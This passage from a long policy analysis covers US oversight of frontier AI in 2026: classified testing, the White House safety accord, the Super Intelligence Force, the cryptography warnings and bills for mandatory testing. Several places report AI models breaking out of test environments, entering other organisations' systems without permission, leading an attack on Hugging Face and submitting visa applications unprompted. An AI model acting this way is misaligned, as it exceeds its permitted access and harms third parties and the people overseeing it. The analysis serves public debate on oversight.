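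Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. OpenAI discovered that the automatic grader for SEC-bench Pro, a public test, did not reliably detect whether a model had found the right flaw. The company wrote a better grading method and sent it to the test's maintainer. If a classified test has the same fault, only officials and perhaps the developer can notice it, and a developer whose model has just passed has little reason to look.

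Outsiders also cannot tell whether a decision is fair or a favour. Homeland Security Newswire warns that people may attribute a good result to political connections and a bad one to a grudge, as many did when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Even an honest tester would struggle to answer such suspicions without evidence.

The secrecy is also uneven, because some companies have heard the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. OpenAI and Anthropic can plan their release dates around the framework, while a small company that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to join without having read it.

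The Semafor column compares AI testing with aviation in the 1920s and concludes that the government has no great secret to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That is probably true, and it makes the secrecy look less sinister. But it also strengthens the case for publishing the framework, since researchers can improve a new method much faster if they can see where it fails.

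### What officials could disclose

The items differ so much in risk that one rule for all of them makes little sense. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the arguments above.

| Item | Benefit of disclosure | Main risk | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of tested models, testing agencies and dates | Shows whether developers use the scheme and which agency to question | Reveals an unreleased product | Publish on the day of release |
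| Definition of a covered model, in words | Lets every developer judge whether to take part | Very small | Publish now |
| Skills tested, tools, budget and number of attempts | Lets outsiders judge what a score means | Gives developers a general idea of how to prepare | Publish now, except for intelligence methods |
| Overall scores | Gives customers a check on the developer's claims | Tells attackers which models are worth misusing | Publish soon after release |
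| Changes that officials requested, and the developer's answer | Shows how much pressure officials apply | May point to a weakness that still exists | Publish once the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Exact numerical threshold | Makes unequal treatment easier to spot | Developers can aim just below it | Show it to Congress and an outside auditor |
| Unrepaired flaws and attack logs | Helps software makers repair their products | Gives attackers a working method | Tell the makers first |
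| Tasks and answers | Lets researchers find faulty tasks | Ruins the test | Keep secret until the test is out of use |

The hardest decision is whether to publish the threshold. OpenAI's public definition of "Critical" shows that a developer can describe a dangerous ability in a few sentences without helping anyone to break into a computer. But if the exact score were public, a developer could keep training a model until it fell one success short. If only the NSA knows the score, the agency could change it from one company to the next without anyone else noticing. An auditor with a security clearance could check that the agency applied the same score to every company.

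Old test tasks lose most of their value to the tester. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier hacking tests because the latest models solve nearly everything in them. The government could release its own old tasks unless they reveal intelligence methods, and researchers could then assess how good the test was.

The first item in the table would be the least risky to disclose. OpenAI had already announced that Astra was coming and might be dangerous, so a short notice on 3 September naming the agency that had tested it and the number of days of testing would have revealed almost nothing to an attacker. If the notice had also stated whether officials asked for a delay, Transformer's claim would be much easier to judge.

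## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the day after Britain published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company promised to control its own models and let an outsider check the controls. Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. Neither step gave the government new legal powers over developers.

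The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from an executive order of 29 September, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. In federal documents, the term now means AI in general, not a machine more intelligent than any human.

### What the six companies promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to:

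- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment of the controls;
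- name an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

The wording about hacking follows the summer's incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The promise covers training, so unlike Executive Order 14409, it also applies to models that a company never plans to release, such as the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

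The accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against a company that makes deceptive claims, for example by telling customers that an auditor has approved its controls when none has.

Some states have gone further. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm notes that the accord puts off federal legislation, saying only that it may make sense "over time".

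The signatories also promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, which creates an antitrust risk because competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The President's signature does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law.

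President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a reporter asked 16 of the companies that had signed whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity but less on public reporting of what the systems could do. FedScoop also doubted that the promises were the only reason for the progress. Companies have their own reasons to test a product before selling it but fewer reasons to publish what they find, and the new accord includes no commitment to publish anything.

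### The dates set in December

The four promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the Force met the six companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
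| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors arrive a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December can study the company's systems but may have no agreed minimum to judge them against. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company writes its own. If so, the six auditors could approve quite different levels of care.

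Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but called the accord nonbinding, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines help a little because outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, which is easier than judging whether its controls are "robust".

### Who sits on the Force and what it must do

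Clayton chairs the Force. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

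Most of what the public knows about the Force's powers comes from a copy of its charter obtained by The Wall Street Journal and Politico. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, says that the White House had released no official details and that several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan beforehand.

The charter gives the Force 120 days to write a report for Trump on the risks of AI. The report must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It must also cover dangers to energy, finance, transport, water and other essential services. The Force may consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, though Trump has said repeatedly that he does not want to stifle the industry.

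The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted the charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is due around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

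Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early.

The Force had already issued its first instruction, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. It acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications to the State Department. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

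No general federal law backs that warning, and the charter describes a legal duty to report as something still to be considered. But the companies had seen the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 by letter in June. A developer that reports late faces no fixed penalty but could still face a severe one.

### An intelligence chief in charge

Clayton's post gives him information that a civilian regulator would struggle to get. As head of the intelligence agencies, he can compare the NSA's test results with secret reports about foreign hackers. If NSA testers discover that a new model can take over a common type of office router, Clayton can find out whether a foreign service is already attacking those routers and tell the President directly.

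CISA waited two months for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, when there was no such line to the President. A single official with access to the President could settle questions like this faster.

The likely drawback is that the government will explain less to the public. A regulator that makes a rule normally publishes a draft, answers comments and gives reasons that a court can review, while an intelligence chief mostly gives advice in secret. A small developer may not be able to find out why officials objected to a release.

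The Force has been only partly open so far. It publicised the December deadlines and its warning to the companies, and Clayton discussed the first meeting on television. These announcements cover what companies should do, but not what officials have learned from testing the models.

Clayton also has little authority over a private developer. His colleagues have stronger powers, since Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and Hegseth's department can refuse to buy from them. Anthropic is supposed to report its failures through a system built by a Pentagon official, to a body that includes Hegseth, who labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A company in that position might well report less than it should.

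### CISA's absence and the shortage of expertise

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, wrote the day after the announcement that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is odd, because the Force must study dangers to power, water and transport, which are CISA's field, and CISA helped design the August testing framework. The charter lists the Department of Homeland Security among the departments the Force should work with, so CISA may contribute through its parent department, though that is a weaker role than a seat of its own.

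The complaint about expertise is also fair when applied to the leaders. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael and Kupor came from the technology business, and none of the four made a career in computer security. The science advisers' study and Cairncross's place in the working group could make up for some of this, although federal technology staff had complained about his office's poor briefings on Mythos.

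Democrats in Congress had a different objection. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Recent history supports Trahan's point. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, and a later president could dissolve the Force just as easily.

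The Justice Department has its own task force, set up by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, is the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force, and will write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures. According to the National Law Review, the task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI case and before they bring charges, which may slow them down.

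### What an outside auditor could check

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than assessing whether they are good enough. If OpenAI's rules allowed its on-call staff to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls had operated as intended.

A more ambitious audit would also measure what the model can do. The accord's four promises don't mention access or clearances, so the entries for them in this table are judgements.

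| Question | Access the auditor needs | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents escape from the test environment? | Network records, and permission to attack the environment | No |
| Do staff respond properly to alerts? | Every alert, and a record of what staff did about it | No |
| Do the safeguards stop hacking requests? | The version that customers use, with enough attempts to find weak points | No |
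| How well can the model hack? | A version without safeguards, good tools and a cyber range | No, if the tests are unclassified |
| Does the model pass the NSA's threshold? | The same version, plus the classified tests and the threshold | Yes |

Most of the work therefore needs the company's cooperation more than the government's. The last question is an exception because a private firm normally needs a government sponsor before its staff can get clearances. So officials would have to choose which auditors to trust with the threshold.

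Reading a random sample of alerts can show an auditor that a company is generally careless, but to find the one mistake that leads to a break-in, the auditor also has to read all the most serious alerts. Suppose monitoring raises 5,000 alerts in a year and staff mishandle 2 per cent of them. If the auditor reads 30 alerts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. With 150 alerts it rises to about 95 per cent, but the chance that those 150 include one particular alert, such as the one of 27 June, is only 3 per cent.

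The findings go to the board committee, which can order repairs. The accord does not commit companies to sharing them with the Force, Congress or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Clayton and Cairncross could ask for the reports through their working group, but a company could refuse. Shareholders in a listed American company can read the auditor's opinion on its accounts, but a hospital that buys an AI model would get nothing similar under the accord.

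Private auditing still has advantages over government testing. CAISI can afford only a few dozen technical staff, while audit firms can charge the companies enough to hire good testers. An auditor can also stay inside a company all year and see models it doesn't plan to release. Irregular's published tests of Astra are more informative than anything American officials have released about that model.

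This arrangement is weak because the company picks and pays the auditor. OpenAI, for example, limited the dates that the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach examined. An auditor who asks to see more may lose the client. A government tester does not depend on the developer for money, although CAISI still needs the developer's consent.

An industry body could remove some of the dependence on a single client. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a proposal by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, for a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The idea may appeal to Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who has said AI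 could be modelled on how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But the brokers' body gets its power from a federal law, and the SEC supervises it. An AI version set up under the accord could expel a developer only from a voluntary scheme, unless Congress gave such verifiers a legal role, as some bills propose.

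## Flaws found by AI models: whom to tell, and the December cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, so one weakness in it can affect banks, websites and military networks at once. The agencies and the companies had assessed the discoveries together. The agencies did not name the companies or the affected systems in their joint statement, which the NSA published on its website.

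The agencies also wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrased this as neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger claim, because the agencies' wording allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

### Two sets of discoveries

Much of today's encryption relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards to replace them. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

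On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to solve the problems underlying those newer standards faster than earlier quantum methods could (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). At the key sizes in real use, the new method is still much slower than existing techniques (Asianet Newsable, *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*). The result left Anthropic with less long-term confidence in this kind of lattice, but it still ranked both standards among the strongest available.

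The agencies were probably warning about something other than Anthropic's published work. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his company had been briefed on "something" that was a big deal and completely separate from that work. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, thought it unclear whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's work, but noted that the NSA mentioned several companies and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged.

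Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The NSA's guidance to operators of national security systems only partly fits that advice. It tells them to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which the agency would be unlikely to do if it believed that method was broken. The list of methods to remove is weak evidence that they are broken, because the NSA had not approved any of them for those systems in the first place.

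The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Cybernews (*No longer a drill*) that the warnings seemed serious but that a break of 256-bit elliptic curves was still a hypothesis. Experts interviewed in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

OpenAI published a joint statement that day with Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The eight companies supported a faster move to NIST's standards but gave no technical detail about the discoveries.

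### Who heard first

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 November | A group of outside cryptographers and the US government | Anthropic's results on lattices |
| 30 November | The public | The same results |
| By 2 December | The US government, from several AI companies | The undisclosed discoveries |
| By 2 December | Cloudflare | "Something" that Prince could not fully describe |
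| 2 December | The public | That discoveries existed, and how the agencies rated the threat |

Officials therefore heard of both sets of discoveries before the public did. It is not known whether they heard of the undisclosed ones before Cloudflare did, or who briefed Cloudflare. Infobae's *CEO de Cloudflare advierte que la inteligencia artificial, y no la computación* (2026) reported that Prince had told Fortune on 1 December that none of the mathematical advances published so far could compromise modern encryption, and that a result that could would be too sensitive to publish at once. Either Cloudflare was briefed within the next day, or Prince already knew more than he could say.

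The partial announcement had drawbacks. The agencies neither confirmed nor ruled out week-old rumours, spread in part by Elon Musk, that a laboratory had broken the encryption behind online banking. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, fell by up to 14 per cent the next day. But if the agencies had named the weak method, they would have told every hostile government with a good AI model where to look.

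Complete silence would have given operators less reason to pay for replacements. Executive Order 14412, which Trump signed in June, already required agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. The NSA now wanted operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

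### Telling the maker first

Security researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair, commonly up to 90 days, and then publish the details. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The delay protects users while no repair exists, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

The practice depends on flaws arriving at a rate people can handle. Suppose three volunteers maintain a widely used program and can check and repair two reported flaws a week. If an AI company sends them 60 reports at once, they will need 30 weeks. When the 90 days run out, they will have repaired about 25, and the finder must either publish 35 unrepaired flaws that attackers could use or keep extending the deadline. Some reports will also be wrong or duplicates, and the volunteers must spend time identifying those.

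Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so many maintainers may have faced a queue of this kind. Each repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then attack users before they install the update. AI models make this comparison faster.

The practice suits cryptography even less well. A weak mathematical method has no single maker, and it must be replaced in each of the thousands of products that use it. Cloudflare began preparing for post-quantum cryptography in 2019 and hopes to finish in 2027, after bringing its target forward by two years. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), 73 per cent of browser connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum encryption but still rely on older certificates to prove identity. Some equipment may never be repairable,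 because, as the NSA warned, the signatures a device uses to check its built-in software can be impossible to update after purchase.

A repair also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. If a foreign service recorded a diplomat's message in 2026 and learns to break the encryption in 2030, it can read the message even if the diplomat's ministry has upgraded its encryption by then. Delaying publication of the attack gives everyone time to protect new messages, but the recorded ones stay exposed to anyone who finds or steals the method.

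### The Treasury's clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days, until 2 July, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

The clearinghouse has three tasks:

- to coordinate scanning for software flaws, so that participants do not get in each other's way;
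- to discover flaws and confirm that they are real;
- to decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches.

If four companies use their models to look for flaws in the same open-source program, its maintainers may receive four differently worded reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse could merge these, test the flaw once and send the maintainers one report with a suggested priority. It could also warn a power company before a scan that might look like an attack.

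This would save maintainers a lot of checking, but someone still has to write the patches. Trump also told the Office of Management and Budget to look for grant money for projects that develop AI tools for detecting flaws. Those tools would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws unless patching also speeds up.

The order does not empower the clearinghouse to make companies report flaws or install patches, nor does it require the clearinghouse to publish figures on its work. It also does not prohibit using reported flaws for intelligence. Before reporting an unpatched flaw, a company might reasonably want to know whether NSA analysts will see it, and for what purpose.

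### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The government has a separate procedure for flaws that its own agencies find, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision whether to disclose a flaw. The White House published the charter in November 2017, during Trump's first term. It favours disclosure unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

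A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that found it notifies the NSA-run secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting it. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and those with a stake have five working days to agree or object. If their specialists cannot settle a disagreement, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which a White House official chairs.

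The board has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. The board tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw it has withheld.

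The members weigh how many people use the product and how badly an attack could hurt them, how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work, how relations with industry would change if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out, and how disclosure or secrecy would affect allies. They can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as publishing protective advice without revealing the flaw.

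The charter exempts some flaws from normal review. Agreements with foreign or private partners, including non-disclosure agreements, can limit what the government may reveal, and so can sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex.

### A flaw in a router

In the earlier example, NSA testers found that the invented model Kestrel could take over a common office router. Suppose about 40,000 American offices, including rural clinics, use the router, and so do several ministries of a hostile state.

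The NSA submits the flaw and recommends restricting it, because its analysts could use it to read the ministries' traffic. Homeland Security objects within a week on behalf of the clinics. Commerce supports disclosure because the router's American maker would lose foreign customers if they learned that Washington had kept the flaw secret. The CIA sides with the NSA. The specialists cannot agree, so the board has to weigh the case.

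| Question | Points towards disclosure | Points towards secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the router? | Clinics and thousands of other American offices | Ministries of a hostile state |
| Can the maker fix it? | Yes, in about six weeks | Many offices may never install the patch |
| Is there another way to get the intelligence? | Perhaps, through an agent or a different flaw | Not quickly |
| Will someone else find it? | Other developers have similar models | Only a few models are good enough today |

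AI most changes the answer to the last question, whether someone else will find the flaw. If ten other teams scan the router's software during the year, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 30 teams it is about 79 per cent. The real chances are not independent, since similar models tend to find similar flaws, but the number of capable teams will grow.

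The yearly review is also slow for this kind of flaw. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If only Kestrel can find a flaw in October, anyone who can afford good graphics cards could be able to find it by the following May, five months before the board's next required review. The board should therefore disclose the router flaw, or at least set a much earlier review date.

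### Flaws found during a government test

The charter was written before AI models could find flaws on their own, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention the process. Whether the process covers Kestrel's discovery depends on who ran the test and on what terms.

If NSA staff run the model on NSA computers and read the result, the agency has found a flaw that the public does not know about, and the charter should apply. If Tarn Labs, Kestrel's developer, finds the flaw in its own tests, Tarn can tell the router's maker without asking anyone. The government then has little to decide, because it cannot keep secret a flaw that the developer is free to report. The discoveries behind the December statement seem to be of this second kind, since the companies made them and brought them to the government.

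A shared test is harder to categorize. The confidentiality terms for early access are meant to protect the developer's secrets, but an agency could argue that they are the kind of partner agreement the charter exempts. The agency might then not send the router flaw to the board, even though Tarn never asked for that. If the test was classified, Tarn's staff might not be free to warn the router's maker either.

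Officials and developers could avoid this by adding a clause to each access agreement that requires any flaw in a third party's product to be reported to the product's maker by default. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would have to submit it to the board for review. The developer would lose nothing under such a clause, but the intelligence agencies would lose some flaws they might otherwise have used.

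### One agency for attack and defence

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American national security systems. Critics see a conflict of interest, because when the agency reports a flaw to the product's maker, it soon loses the ability to use that flaw. The spread of AI models adds to their concern. The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, tests them early and keeps the records of the process for deciding what to do with the flaws.

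The best-known case against the NSA involves EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows that is widely attributed to the agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and the next month criminals or state hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. A flaw kept secret can leak if its holder's security fails, and AI laboratories now hold similar secrets.

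The usual reply is that attack and defence need the same skill. People who break into foreign networks know which weaknesses matter in practice and see what rival services use. A purely defensive agency would have to rebuild that knowledge or ask for it. A review group appointed by President Obama nevertheless recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency. The NSA instead merged the two sides more closely in 2016. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, although the flaw would have been useful for spying.

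The December warning gives some support to the NSA's defenders, because the agency urged a move to better encryption even though this will also make its own targets' messages harder to read. But it addressed the advice mainly to the operators of American national security systems, and new encryption does not protect foreign messages the NSA may already have stored. If the undisclosed discoveries ever make old encryption readable, the NSA can benefit from them while helping Americans defend against them.

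The NSA's skill justifies letting it test models and study flaws, but not having it run the secretariat as well. CISA or the National Cyber Director's office could keep the register and receive every flaw at the same time as the NSA, without any loss of expertise. There would then be a record outside the NSA of how long it held each flaw before submitting it.

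## Bills that would make testing mandatory

The NSA can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. On 10 November 2026 two House members, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a bill to make such tests mandatory. By early December other members had proposed three more measures for federal checks on frontier models. None of the four has become law, but all would give officials some legal power to stop a dangerous model, which Executive Order 14409 does not give them.

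Proposals for mandatory testing predate Claude Mythos Preview. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the government before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that did not comply would have paid at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

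### The four proposals

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review powerful models before release. The FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would rely more on private firms that the government would license to check the largest developers. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

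On the same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. The bill would require developers to write safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

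*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the last three bills share a structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | American AI Security Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models | Frontier models |
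| Who checks | NSA | Licensed private verifiers, under a Commerce regulator | A Commerce regulator | A Commerce regulator and outside checkers |
| What starts a check | First release, or deployment after a substantial change | Nothing in particular: the largest developers face continuous checks | A planned release | – |
| Time limit | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Reports at least twice a year | – | – |
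| Power to block | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No release without approval | Emergency order against a serious and immediate danger |
| What the public sees | – | Reports on models; safety frameworks of the larger developers | – | More disclosure by developers |
| Stronger state laws | – | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

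A dash marks an unconfirmed point. The FRONTIER column combines the July bill with the changes Trahan has announced, so some details may differ in her final text.

The bills differ most in what triggers a check. A check triggered by a planned release misses models that a developer uses only internally, such as the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act applies earlier, counting a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model above the threshold, according to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Commerce Secretary's emergency order could also cover a model's development and internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

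### Why the sponsors want compulsion

Rep. Josh Gottheimer wrote in June that after Anthropic announced Mythos, responsible companies had shown they would work with the government to protect vulnerable organisations. But officials "cannot trust that that will always be the norm", he wrote in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*.

Schiff argues that a company that delays a model to make it safer can lose customers to one that doesn't, so even executives who want to be careful have a reason to hurry. He called this a "collective action problem" and said that profit made it worse, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A legal duty would remove part of the disadvantage, because every American competitor above the threshold would face the same wait.

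Rep. Sara Jacobs points to the summer's incidents. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she said that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". These incidents are a good argument for incident reporting and for supervising internal tests, but a weaker one for testing finished models before release.

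A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar case to Senate leaders on 16 September. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluations of models during development and before release.

### What the NSA would do under Gottheimer's bill

The American AI Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk, the developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable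 serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government didn't complete the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

Suppose the bill has become law, and Tarn Labs, the invented company from the earlier example, has finished a second model called Kestrel 2. Its spring might look like this:

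- **1 March:** Tarn gives the NSA access to Kestrel 2 and the required information.
- **22 March:** Testers find that the model can write a working exploit for a program that many water utilities use for remote access.
- **31 March:** The first 30 days end, and the extension begins. The testers spend it checking whether Tarn's safeguards block requests for such exploits.
- **28 April:** The NSA recommends a stricter filter.
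- **30 April:** The extension ends.
- **12 May:** Tarn finishes the filter and releases Kestrel 2.

The deadline applies to the NSA's work but not to the repairs, so Tarn has waited 72 days even though the review took fewer than 60. If the testers had still been working on 30 April, Tarn could have released Kestrel 2 the next day without the filter.

The release-by-default rule protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it also risks letting dangerous models through if an overworked NSA runs late. At the pace of releases that Frazier and Rozenshtein cited, the NSA would have about four models under review at once if each review took 60 days, and more if developers also had to submit major updates. Congress could lower the risk by letting the agency ask a judge for a little more time when it has found something serious.

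### The cost of a 60-day wait

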